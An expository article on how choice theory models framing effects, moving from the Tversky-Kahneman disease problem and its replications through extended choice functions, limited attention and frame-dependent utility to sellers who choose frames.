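# Modelling framing effects in choice theory: utility, attention and order of presentation

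## What is a framing effect, and why does the standard model of choice exclude it?

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are presented in a different way. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the example of ground beef that is 80% lean and 20% fat, for which a shopper may well pay more when the label mentions the lean. Choice theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose, normally assumes that a choice depends only on the available options. If a change of label can reverse a choice, then a choice made under one label is weaker evidence of the shopper's preferences than the theory assumes.

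### The disease problem

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving no one. In that group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

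The two wordings describe the same outcomes, since saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. Expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, can account for either majority's choice on its own. It allows a cautious person to prefer 200 certain survivors and a bolder person to prefer the chance of saving everybody. But it does not allow the same person's preference to reverse when only the wording changes.

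Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. A simplified version, which leaves out the full theory's distortion of probabilities, takes the value of a gain or loss to be the square root of its size, with a minus sign for losses. A sure gain of 200 lives is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of gaining 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8.2, so people choose the sure programme. A sure loss of 400 is worth −20, but a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so they choose the gamble. The choices differ because the wording changes the reference point, while the value curve stays the same.

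Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment could not show any individual student reversing a choice. But if every student had a settled answer to each question and the two groups were alike, at least 72% − 22% = 50% of students would have chosen the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. If students answer partly at random, the 50-point gap could instead reflect a shift in everyone's probability of choosing the sure programme, which is one reason to model choice with probabilities.

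Later researchers have repeatedly found the effect, though it is usually smaller. In 2014 Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples and found a standardised difference of 0.60 (99% interval 0.53 to 0.67), against 1.13 in the original. The size barely varied between samples beyond what chance would produce. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the question about COVID restrictions for 1,000 American survey respondents in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. His wording was saving 200 "of those 600 people", which may have made the arithmetic easier to see. Most other replications from the same year did find the effect.

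The most recent large replication, DeKay's *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), tested 1,697 American adults who roughly matched the census except on education and, slightly, on age. Each person faced four scenarios (a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire). With the usual wording, participants took the risky option in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. This gap is half the original one, and it is based on only 118 people because most of the sample saw variants of the wording.

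"200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean *at least* 200. DeKay therefore gave 477 people both halves of every outcome, either as the numbers saved and not saved or as the numbers not dying and dying. With these complete descriptions, 25.0% chose the risky option in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. This gap of about 10 points is less than half the gap with the original wording, but earlier and much smaller studies of complete descriptions had typically found no gap.

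### Rewording, marking, ordering

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's own conception of the problem, which depends only partly on the wording. Choice theorists need something an observer can record. Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008) defines a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects choice. Three kinds of presentation fit this definition, and they behave differently enough to be treated separately.

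The disease problem and the beef label reword the same facts. Kühberger distinguishes this from emphasis framing, where a speaker calls aid to the poor a humanitarian act or a budget problem. Those descriptions raise different considerations, so a change of opinion between them isn't puzzling. The evidence is uneven even for rewordings. Effects on the appeal of a single attribute, such as fat content, look robust. In meta-analyses, messages that stress either the benefit of acting or the harm of failing to act, such as health messages, have had very small and mostly insignificant effects. Some psychologists, including Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) in *The Psychology of Framing*, regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information.

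That reply is harder to make about a pair of gambles in the textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. Participants in an online experiment chose between two roulettes:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette A | 90%: $0 | 6%: $45 | 1%: $30 | 3%: −$15 |
| Roulette B | 90%: $0 | 7%: $45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |

Of about 4,000 people, 51% chose A. The experimenters also offered the same two roulettes with one colour on each split into two. A's 3% chance of losing $15 became 1% on green and 2% on yellow, and B's 7% chance of winning $45 became 6% on red and 1% on black. In this version, B is at least as good as A on every colour and better on two, and 93% chose it. Both versions show every prize and probability. The likely explanation is that, in the unsplit version, people ignore the colours that look alike and compare only A's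 $30 win with B's $10 loss on green.

Marking singles out one option without changing the descriptions. For example, an online shop may preselect a default or label one product a "best-seller". The label is a doubtful case because buyers may learn something about quality from it, and responding to information about quality is not a framing effect in Salant and Rubinstein's sense.

Order of presentation can mean the order of the options, such as candidates on a ballot, or the order of their attributes, as when a catalogue gives every camera's price before its resolution. Only one candidate can be at the top of a ballot, but the order of attributes is the same for every option. It therefore favours no option directly, and can affect choice only through the way people combine what they read.

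### Menus, choice functions and IIA

The standard model begins with a set X of all the options a person might face. A *menu* A is any non-empty subset of X. A *choice function* c gives the chosen option c(A) for every menu, including menus the person will never face. For example, a job-seeker's choice function covers every collection of offers she could have received.

So far this allows almost any behaviour. The standard model adds one rationality condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which Osborne and Rubinstein call property α. Under IIA, removing an option that the person did not choose leaves the choice unchanged. In symbols, if B is a subset of A and c(A) is in B, then c(B) = c(A). For example, a diner who picks salmon from salmon, steak and snails should still pick salmon when the snails run out.

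On a finite set X, a choice rule satisfies IIA exactly when it maximises an ordering. If it maximises an ordering, the best item in a large menu is still the best in any smaller menu that contains it, so IIA holds. Conversely, if IIA holds, the ranking can be built from the choices. Let a₁ be the choice from X, a₂ the choice once a₁ is removed, a₃ the choice once a₁ and a₂ are removed, and so on. If aₘ is the highest-ranked member of a menu A, then everything in A belongs to the set {aₘ, aₘ₊₁, …, aₙ}, and the choice from that set was aₘ. Shrinking the set to A removes only unchosen options, so by IIA the choice from A is also aₘ.

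With three options, there are 24 possible choice functions (three possible picks from the full menu, times two from each of the three pairs). Only six satisfy IIA, one for each way of ranking the options. Economists usually represent the ranking by assigning each option x a number u(x), its utility, and describe people as maximising utility. They need only assume that people behave as if they consulted these numbers.

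### No place for the wording

In this model, the disease problem has two options, the sure programme s and the gamble g, which form one menu, {s, g}. The choice function c must return one answer for that menu. No choice function can describe someone who would pick s when the question counts survivors and g when it counts deaths, because c depends only on the menu and not on how the question is worded. An observer who insists on the model has to call the two answers a contradiction.

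A *choice correspondence* may return several options from one menu, so the observer can write C({s, g}) = {s, g} and call the person indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if a choice only has to be *a* best option, universal indifference rationalises every choice function. Indifference also describes the behaviour poorly, because it gives people no reason to lean one way under one wording and the other way under another. Someone indifferent between s and g would choose s under either wording if it saved one more life, whereas a person who recoils from 400 certain deaths is unlikely to accept 399. Salant and Rubinstein describe the correspondence as the data available to an observer who knows that choices are sensitive to the frame but never sees which frame was in force. In some of their examples, it carries no information about the decision.

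The remaining way to defend the standard model is to say that the options were different. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on games and decisions, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant picks salmon over steak, then learns that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, both of which he detests, and changes his order to steak. That violates IIA. But the longer menu has taught him that the kitchen is probably good, and if steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful one count as separate options, an ordinary ranking explains his choices. Counting "200 saved" and "400 dead" as separate options is harder to justify, because the rewording taught the students nothing about the disease. It would also leave the two questions with no options in common, so no pair of answers could conflict and the model would predict nothing about rewording. Salant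 and Rubinstein keep the options as they are and let the choice depend on both the menu and the frame.

### When choices are probabilities

Real choice data are mostly percentages, so theorists also use a *stochastic choice rule*, which gives the probability p(x, A) that x is chosen from the menu A. These probabilities may describe a population or one person over many occasions. The counterpart of utility maximisation is *random utility*, in which the probabilities come from a mixture of people, or of states of one person, each maximising some utility. The mixture must be the same for every menu.

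A stricter rule, from the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, gives each option a positive weight w(x) and makes its probability proportional to that weight:

p(x, A) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all y in A).

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. Economists often call this IIA too, but it is a different condition from the one on choice functions. Every Luce rule is a random utility rule. If you add independent noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, to the logarithm of each option's weight and choose the option with the highest total, you get Luce's probabilities.

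In Osborne and Rubinstein's online experiments, camera A has an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, B has 8.3 and 9, and C has 8.1 and 7, so C is worse than B on both counts. When offered all three, 30% of respondents chose A, 68% B and 2% C. Luce's rule fits these shares exactly with weights of 30, 68 and 2, and predicts that without C, 30/98 ≈ 31% would choose A and 69% B. Under random utility, the 2% who chose C could switch to either A or B, but everyone else's choice stays the same, so A's share must be between 30% and 32%. When only A and B were offered, 48% chose A and 52% B. About 1,300 people answered each version, and both predictions are wrong by far more than sampling error could explain.

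The camera experiment changed the menu. Framing leaves the menu unchanged, so the failure of random utility is easier to miss. An observer who recorded only the menu would pool Tversky and Kahneman's two groups and find that about 47% of the 307 students chose the sure programme. Random utility fits that share perfectly, with 47% of people ranking s above g and 53% ranking g above s. But the share was 72% under one wording and 22% under the other, and random utility cannot match both. It allows rankings to differ between people, but p(s, {s, g}) does not depend on the frame, so it can take only one value.

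Theorists who model framing effects have worked mainly with three hypotheses about what a frame does to the chooser. The first is that it changes value, so that a marked or favourably worded option is worth more to the person at the moment of choice. The second is that it changes what the person notices, so that an option can go unchosen because the person never considered it. The third is that it changes the order in which the person processes the information, and therefore how much weight each piece gets.

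## How do Salant and Rubinstein make the frame part of the choice problem?

Salant and Rubinstein let choice depend on the frame as well as the menu. They take a finite set X of options and a set F of frames, and define an *extended choice problem* as a pair (A, f), where A is a menu of options from X and f is a frame in F. An *extended choice function* c assigns one option c(A, f) from A to every such pair.

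For the disease problem, F contains two frames, "saved" and "die". A student who sides with the majority under each wording has c({s, g}, saved) = s and c({s, g}, die) = g. These answers don't contradict each other, because they belong to different extended problems. Of the four possible extended choice functions, two give the same choice under both wordings, one matches the majority choices and one reverses them.

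The mathematics allows f to matter to a rational chooser. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who picks a man from the set A for a woman f. The best man may well depend on f, and a rational matchmaker should take this into account because matches with different women are different outcomes. Salant and Rubinstein therefore limit the model to cases where f affects choice only through psychology or through the procedure that the person follows. The modeller has to judge whether a case qualifies before looking at any choices, which can be hard, as with the online shop's "best-seller" label.

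### Six kinds of frame

Salant and Rubinstein give six examples of what f might be, each with a rule that someone might follow.

| Frame | What f records | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Which option x is the default | Keeps x if its utility plus a bonus β(x) is at least the utility of every other option; otherwise takes the option with the highest utility |
| List | The order of the options | Takes the first option whose value exceeds a threshold, or the last option if none does |
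| Limited attention | The number n of options she can consider | Takes the option she likes best among the first n that come to her attention |
| Advertising | The number of adverts i(x) for each option x | Takes the option with the highest i(x) × u(x) |
| Two-stage access | Which options appear at the first stage | Takes the best first-stage option if it reaches a threshold or if nothing is still to come; otherwise takes the best second-stage option |
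| Deadline | The time t available | Takes the best of the options that she can assess within t |

To illustrate the default rule, suppose three pension funds, x, y and z, give an employee utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the default fund gains a bonus of 1.5. If her employer offers x and y with x as the default, she compares 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 with 2 and stays in x. If y is the default instead, she stays in y. If the employer offers all three with x as the default, she compares 2.5 with 3 and moves to z.

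An observer can see a default or a ballot order directly. The number of options someone can seriously consider is harder to see, and Salant and Rubinstein call it only "sometimes observable".

In all six examples the frame comes from outside. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, object that people often make their own frames. They set themselves deadlines to beat procrastination, they narrow their attention to avoid things they would regret, and their aspirations shift with what they have done. In Dalton and Ghosal's model, actions feed back into the frame, and a long-run outcome is an action and a frame that sustain each other. A person who understands the feedback chooses the best such pair, but someone who takes the current frame as fixed may settle for a worse one, such as a modest job that keeps his aspirations too low for him to want a better job. The two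 people behave identically when actions have no effect on the frame, which is the case Salant and Rubinstein model.

The objection also matters for measurement. If people set their own deadlines, choices under short and long deadlines may differ partly because different kinds of people set them. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning deadlines at random.

### When nobody records the frame

An observer who never sees the frame can only pool a person's choices from each menu. Salant and Rubinstein call the result the *induced choice correspondence*:

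C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some f in F}.

C(A) contains every option that the person chooses from A in at least one frame. For the employee, C({x, y}) = {x, y} and C({y, z}) = {y, z}, since in both pairs she stays in whichever fund is the default. But C({x, z}) = {z}, because x reaches only 2.5 even with its bonus, which is less than z's 3. She chooses y from the full menu in some frames and z in others, so C({x, y, z}) = {y, z}.

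Salant and Rubinstein show that every choice correspondence is induced by some extended choice function (Observation 1). To prove it, take any correspondence C and let the frames be the options themselves. In frame x, the person chooses x from A if x belongs to C(A), and otherwise chooses some member of C(A). She never chooses anything outside C(A), and she chooses each member of C(A) in that member's own frame, so her choices from A across all frames are exactly C(A).

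The frames in this proof are little more than instructions to take a particular option when it is available, and they are not psychologically realistic. But they are enough to show that any record of choices is consistent with framing if the observer cannot see the frames and places no limits on how they work.

The result depends on leaving the frame out of the data. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, argue that economists have no reason to ignore such information when they can observe it, as with the order of dishes on a menu or products in a brochure. In one example, someone receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and takes the top one, candidate A's, without reading either. An observer who records only the names will infer that this person prefers A to B, but one who also records the order could reverse the pile and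 see whether the choice changes.

### One ordering for each frame

Salant and Rubinstein restrict how frames work so that choices could refute their theory even when the frames are hidden. An extended choice function is a *Salient Consideration* function if every frame f has its own ordering of the options, and c(A, f) is always the highest-ranked member of A in that ordering. A person may then reverse her choice when the frame changes, but within any one frame she behaves like a standard utility maximiser. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, point out that an observer finds this pattern when choices satisfy the usual consistency conditions within each frame. With three options there are 24 ordinary choice functions, so with two frames there are 24 × 24 = 576 extended ones, of which Salient Consideration allows 6 × 6 = 36.

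All of the six example rules except limited attention produce one ordering for each frame. Under the default rule, adding the bonus to the default's utility gives one ordering for each default. The two-stage rule lets the person reject the first stage and wait, but it also gives one ordering for any given first stage. First-stage options that reach the threshold rank highest, followed by second-stage options and then first-stage options below the threshold.

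If an observer pools the choices of a Salient Consideration function across frames, he gets the options that come top of the menu in at least one ordering. He can test whether choices fit this pattern without seeing any frames. *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart, 2020) restates a 1981 theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski that a correspondence arises from a set of orderings in this way exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is the version of property α for correspondences, under which an option that the person sometimes chooses from a large menu is also one she sometimes chooses from any smaller menu containing it. The second, Aizerman's axiom, is that removing options she never chooses from a menu must not bring any new option into the chosen set. Hidden frames of this kind therefore cannot explain someone who always takes x from {x, y, z} and always takes y from {x, y}, because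 if x is top of the full menu in some frame, it is also top of {x, y} in that frame.

Salant and Rubinstein then ask when a single relation ≻, where a ≻ b means "a beats b", can summarise the pooled choices. The relation must be asymmetric (a and b cannot beat each other) and transitive (if a beats b and b beats d, then a beats d), and C(A) must consist of the options in A that nothing else in A beats. The relation may be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs neither option beats the other.

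Salant and Rubinstein also need a condition called *property γ-extended*. If a person chooses x from A in some frame and from B in some frame, she must also choose x from A ∪ B in some frame. They prove in *Proposition 1* that a correspondence C comes from an asymmetric and transitive relation if and only if it is the induced correspondence of some Salient Consideration function with property γ-extended.

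In the pension example, the relation has only one entry, z ≻ x, because the choice between x and z is the only pairwise choice that doesn't depend on the default. The pooled choices from each menu are exactly the funds that no other fund in that menu beats: both funds from {x, y} and from {y, z}, only z from {x, z}, and y and z from the full menu.

To derive the relation from choices, let x ≻ y mean that the person chooses x from {x, y} in every frame. (Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a similar relation for judging welfare, in which x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.) Suppose that x ≻ y and y ≻ z. She can't choose y from {x, y, z} in any frame, because she would then also choose y from {x, y} in that frame. She can't choose z either, because she would then also choose it from {y, z}. So she chooses x from {x, y, z} in every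 frame, and therefore from {x, z} too, which means that x ≻ z. Property γ-extended ensures that if no single rival beats an option, she chooses that option from the whole menu in some frame.

The converse starts with a relation ≻ and again uses the options as frames. In frame a, the person uses a full ordering that extends ≻ and ranks above a only the options that beat a. If nothing in A beats x, then x ranks first in A in frame x. If some option in A beats x, that option ranks above x in every frame, so the person never chooses x from A. For the pension funds, the ordering is z, x, y in frame x, and y ranks first in frame y. The default rule produces the same orderings. With x as the default, for example, z, x and y are worth 3, 2.5 and 2.

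*Proposition 2* covers the more familiar case of a complete and transitive relation, which is a ranking with ties. It replaces γ-extended with a stronger condition, *property γ⁺-extended*. If the person chooses x from A in some frame and y from B in some frame, and y is also in A, then there must be a frame in which she chooses x from A ∪ B. The employee violates this condition. She takes x from {x, y} when x is the default, and y from {y, z} when y is the default, but she never takes x from all three. A ranking would have to put x level with y and y level with z, but z above x, which is impossible.

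The stronger condition makes ties transitive. If x ties with y and y ties with z, the person sometimes chooses x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. By γ⁺-extended, she sometimes chooses x from all three, and therefore from {x, z}. The same argument with x and z swapped shows that she sometimes chooses z from {x, z}, so x and z tie. Of the six rules, only the advertising rule and the list rule have this property.

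Even when a ranking with ties exists, a tie need not mean that the person is indifferent. Under the list rule, all options above the threshold tie, although the person may value some much more than others. A planner who could reorder the list would put the more valued options first.

### Adverts and moods

Advertising satisfies the conditions of Proposition 2, but its choice correspondence carries no information. The person chooses the option with the highest i(x) × u(x), where i(x) is the number of adverts for x, so any option can win with enough adverts. If u(x) = 10 and u(y) = 1, for example, 11 adverts for y beat one for x. C(A) is therefore the whole of A for every menu A, as it would be for someone who chose at random.

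An observer who counts the adverts can measure the ratio of the same person's utilities, u(x)/u(y), as precisely as he likes by trying enough combinations. If she picks x when y has 9 adverts to x's one, and picks y when y has 11, then u(x) is between 9 and 11 times u(y). Larger numbers of adverts can narrow the range further. For example, if she picks x when x has 10 adverts and y has 99, the ratio is at least 9.9.

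Sometimes no relation fits the pooled choices. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person with the ordering x, y, z who takes the highest-ranked option when in a good mood and the lowest-ranked when in a bad mood. This is a Salient Consideration function with two frames, since the bad mood corresponds to the ordering z, y, x. From {x, y, z} she sometimes takes x and sometimes z, but never y, while from any pair she sometimes takes each option. To explain why she never takes y from the full menu, a relation would need x or z to beat y. But then she would never choose y from the pair containing that option, and she sometimes does. In terms of Proposition 1, property γ-extended fails because she chooses y over x in one frame and over z in the other, but never over both in the same frame.

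These pooled choices are still *path independent*, meaning that choosing from two parts of a menu, and then from the winners, gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) uses the same pattern to illustrate this property. It proves that choices are path independent exactly when a set of orderings explains them, so the only requirement the mood example fails is that a single relation explain the choices.

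The pooled choices also don't reveal how many moods there are. Someone with four moods, whose orderings were x, y, z; x, z, y; z, y, x; and z, x, y, would produce the same correspondence. An observer who recorded the mood along with each choice would see the difference.

### Considering only the first few options

In the limited-attention model, an extended problem is a pair (A, n), where A is the menu and n is the number of options the person can evaluate, which is at most the size of A. She has an *attention ordering* O, which determines what she looks at first, and a *preference ordering* P. From (A, n) she chooses the option that ranks highest in P among the first n members of A in O.

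Suppose she notices x first, then y, then z (x O y O z), but likes z best, then y, then x (z P y P x). Her choices are as follows.

| Menu | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | y | – |
| {x, z} | x | z | – |
| {y, z} | y | z | – |
| {x, y, z} | x | y | z |

With n = 2, she chooses y from {x, y, z} because she looks only at x and y and prefers y. If x becomes unavailable, she looks at y and z and chooses z. Removing an option she did not choose has changed her choice while the frame stayed at n = 2. IIA therefore fails within a single frame, so the rule is not a Salient Consideration function.

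The deadline rule also stops people from considering every option, but it satisfies Salient Consideration. With ten minutes available, whether someone can assess an insurance policy depends only on how long that policy takes to assess, so an observer can put all the policies that take too long at the bottom of one ordering. Under limited attention, whether someone considers an option depends on which other options are in the menu, and no fixed ordering can reproduce that.

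A transitive relation nevertheless describes the pooled choices. Let a ≻ b mean that a comes before b in both O and P. From {a, b}, the person chooses whichever option comes first in O when n = 1 and whichever comes first in P when n = 2, so she chooses b at some n unless a ≻ b. Likewise, if no option in a larger menu A is ahead of a in both orderings, she chooses a when n is just large enough for her to reach it.

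O and P have the same role in this relation, although only P describes what she wants. In the example, the orderings are opposites, so no option beats another and C(A) = A for every menu. A second person who notices z first and x last, and who likes x best and z least, has the same correspondence. An observer who doesn't know n cannot tell which of them prefers x to z. An observer who knows n can tell from one choice by each person from the menu {x, z} with n = 2, because the original chooser takes z and the second person takes x.

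Salant and Rubinstein give three axioms that characterise the model when the observer knows n:

- *Attention 1*: if she chooses a from {a, b} when n = 1, then she never chooses b when n = 1 from any menu that contains both.
- *Attention 2*: if she chooses a from {a, b} when n = 2, then she never chooses b from any menu that contains both when she considers the whole menu.
- *Attention 3*: suppose that x is less accessible than every option in A, meaning that with n = 1 she chooses y from {x, y} for every y in A. Then adding x to A does not change her choice as long as n stays the same.

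In the example, she chooses y from {x, y} when n = 2. She still chooses y when z, which she notices last, is added, as Attention 3 requires. But the axiom allows her choice to change when x is added to {y, z}, because she notices x first.

Anyone who follows the model satisfies all three axioms. Conversely, every extended choice function that satisfies the axioms comes from some O and P. The converse is more useful because its proof shows how to find the two orderings. An observer gets O from choices between pairs when n = 1, and P from choices between the same pairs when n = 2.

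These must be orderings, without cycles. Suppose the pairs with n = 1 gave x before y, y before z and z before x. By Attention 1, she could not choose any of the three from {x, y, z} when n = 1, since each loses to one of the others. But she must choose something, so there is no cycle. Attention 2 rules out cycles in P by the same argument, applied to {x, y, z} when n = 3.

We still have to show that the two orderings predict every other choice. Take any menu A and any n, and let B contain the first n members of A according to O. When she faces B alone, she considers all of it, so by Attention 2 she chooses the option that ranks highest in P. If we then add the other members of A to B one at a time, in the order given by O, each new option is less accessible than those already there, so by Attention 3 her choice never changes. Her choice from A is therefore the P-best of the first n.

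With three options, the six choices from pairs (three pairs, each with n = 1 and n = 2) determine the three choices from the full menu. Without the axioms, a person could make these nine choices in 2⁶ × 3³ = 1,728 ways. The model allows only 36, one for each combination of an attention ordering and a preference ordering. Observed choices can therefore contradict the model. When they fit it, an observer can separate what the person notices from what she wants, but only if the observer knows n.

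Without a model of this kind, an observer would have to see a choice for every combination of menu and frame. Suppose the frame is the set of options a shop marks. Even if marks on unavailable options don't count, there are 26 combinations with three options and 59,048 with ten. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, build on Salant and Rubinstein's framework and call the general function over menus and frames "data-hungry". They keep the menu fixed and vary only the marks, which leaves 1,024 combinations for ten options. They have in mind shops such as Amazon, where the range of products hardly changes.

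## What if a frame raises the utility of the options it marks?

Suppose an online shop always stocks the same products but changes which of them carry a "recommended" banner. If a product sells better with the banner, the banner may make shoppers value it more. Cheung and Masatlioglu model this effect with a fixed menu X. The frame F is the set of marked options, which may be empty or the whole menu. Each option x has a utility u(x) and a boost v(x), which is zero or more. The shopper values x at u(x) + v(x) if the shop marks it and at u(x) if not, and she chooses the option with the highest value. Her choice c(F) can be any option in X, including an unmarked one. The default rule in the pension example is the special case in which the frame always marks exactly one option.

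Here is an example with three options.

| Option | Utility u | Boost v | Value unmarked | Value marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the shop marks nothing, she takes a. Marking c raises its value only to 4, so she still takes a. Marking b raises its value to 6, so she takes b whatever else the shop marks. Of the eight possible frames, she takes a in four and b in four.

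In this model, a mark affects only the option that carries it, so marking b never changes how a compares with c. That excludes cases where a banner on an expensive camera makes the mid-priced one look like good value. Marks also never reduce an option's value. (If every mark is a warning, the modeller can count the absence of a warning as the mark.)

In any given frame, the shopper has a single ordering of the options, so she satisfies Salient Consideration. But when the menu never changes, that condition rules out no choices, because any option she picks from X could be at the top of some ordering. An observer can then test the model only by comparing her choices across frames.

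### Unmarking an option she did not choose

Cheung and Masatlioglu's central axiom is *independence of irrelevant framed alternatives* (IIFA). If the shop removes the mark from an option that the shopper did not choose, her choice stays the same. In symbols, if F′ is a subset of F and c(F) does not lose its mark, then c(F′) = c(F). The model implies this because the chosen option keeps its value while the values of the others fall or stay the same.

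The axiom splits into two parts:

- *IIFA(1)* applies when the chosen option has a mark and keeps it. For example, the shopper takes b when the shop marks b and c, so she must still take b when the shop unmarks c.
- *IIFA(2)* applies when the chosen option has no mark. She takes a when the shop marks only c, so she must still take a when the shop marks nothing.

IIFA(1) has the same form as IIA, with the set of marked options in place of the menu. IIFA(2) has no counterpart in the standard model, where people never choose anything outside the menu. IIFA is therefore stronger than IIA. For example, a customer might take tea when a café marks tea, coffee or both, but take coffee when it marks neither. She satisfies IIFA(1), because she takes tea when the café marks both and when it marks only tea. But she violates IIFA(2), because she chooses unmarked tea over marked coffee, yet takes coffee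 when neither is marked.

With two options there are four frames, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible choice rules. IIFA(1) allows eight of them, and the two parts together allow six. Two of these six rules always choose the same drink. The other four choose the marked drink when only one is marked, and differ in what they choose when the café marks both or neither. IIA excludes none of the 16 rules when there are only two options. With three options, IIFA allows 33 of the 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules.

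### Recovering utilities from choices

Cheung and Masatlioglu prove in *Theorem 1* that IIFA is also sufficient for choices to fit frame-dependent utility, provided the choices are observed for every frame with up to three marked options. With ten options, this requires 176 frames instead of all 1,024.

The proof treats the marked and unmarked versions of each option as separate items and ranks them. Let a be the shopper's choice when the shop marks nothing, and suppose the shop then marks only x. If she takes some unmarked option, then by IIFA(2) she would also take it when the shop marks nothing, so it must be a. She therefore either switches to x or stays with a. We call x a challenger if she switches.

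Now suppose the shop marks two challengers, x and y. She must take one of them, because if she took an unmarked option she would also take it when the shop marked only x. Her choices from these pairs give a ranking of the marked challengers, provided there are no cycles. Suppose there were a cycle, in which she takes x over y, y over z and z over x, and let the shop mark all three. By the same reasoning she must take one of the three, and by IIFA(1) she would also take that one from both pairs that contain it. That is impossible, because each option in the cycle loses one of its pairs. The same argument shows where the marked version of a belongs in the ranking.

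The observer can then give the marked challengers values above u(a), in the order of the ranking, and give all other options except a values below u(a). These values also predict her choices in larger frames. If she chose any other option in a larger frame, IIFA would imply that she chose it in some frame with at most two marks, where the observer has already seen her choose differently.

Her behaviour therefore depends only on her favourite when nothing is marked, which options beat this favourite when marked, and how she ranks those options when they are marked. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that an observer can learn nothing more about u and v from her choices. In the example, he learns only that she takes b if it is marked and a otherwise. Utilities of 5, 1 and 4 for a, b and c, with boosts of 0.5, 10 and 0, would produce the same choices in all eight frames. But with these numbers she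 prefers c to b when neither is marked, while with the original numbers she prefers b to c, so the observer cannot predict which she would take if a sold out. He also cannot measure the boost to b, since he knows only that it exceeds the gap between u(a) and u(b). He could learn more by also varying the menu, or from choice probabilities.

### A seller who chooses the frame

In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) study a profit-maximising seller who chooses both the menu and the frame. In most of their analysis, the frame raises the value buyers place on an attribute that every product has, such as quality, so larger or better products gain more. One of their examples is classical music in a shop, which experimenters have found leads people to buy more expensive wine. Salant and Siegel assume that the effect wears off after the purchase, based on theories of memory in which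 people soon forget irrelevant and infrequent inputs. A buyer who then finds that she paid more than the product is worth to her returns it for a full refund and buys nothing else.

The buyer picks a product by its boosted utility but decides whether to keep it by its true utility. If buyers are all alike and the seller can offer any menu, framing doesn't increase his profit, because he can already charge them the full value of the product. Framing does increase his profit if returning the product costs the buyer something.

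Framing also raises the seller's profit when a regulator makes the seller offer a cheap basic package, as with cable television in the United States. Suppose x units of service are worth 10x to each buyer and cost the seller x²/2 to provide. The total surplus, 10x − x²/2, is highest at 10 units. The regulator requires the seller to offer 4 units for 20, which would give the buyer a surplus of 20.

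| | Units sold | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 10 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Frame adds 2 to the value of each unit | 12 | 116 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Frame adds 4 to the value of each unit | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With the weaker frame, the buyer values each unit at 12 in the shop. The eight units beyond the basic package seem worth 96 to her, so she is willing to pay 20 + 96 = 116 for 12 units. At home, the 12 units are worth 120, so she keeps them. The last two units cost the seller 22 to provide but are worth only 20 to the buyer, so the total surplus falls. With the stronger frame, she would pay up to 104 for 10 units in the shop, but the seller charges 100 because she would return them at any higher price. The regulation then has no effect. Salant and Siegel prove that if the seller can produce more than the efficient amount,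 buyers always either get no surplus, as with the stronger frame, or buy too much, as with the weaker one.

Framing can raise total surplus when buyers differ in their willingness to pay and the seller can't tell them apart. Without a frame, a seller who offers a cheap basic version has to lower the price of the premium version, or buyers willing to pay more will choose the basic one. If only a few buyers have a low willingness to pay, he does better to ignore them. A frame that makes the premium version look better to the buyers willing to pay more lets him sell a basic version as well.

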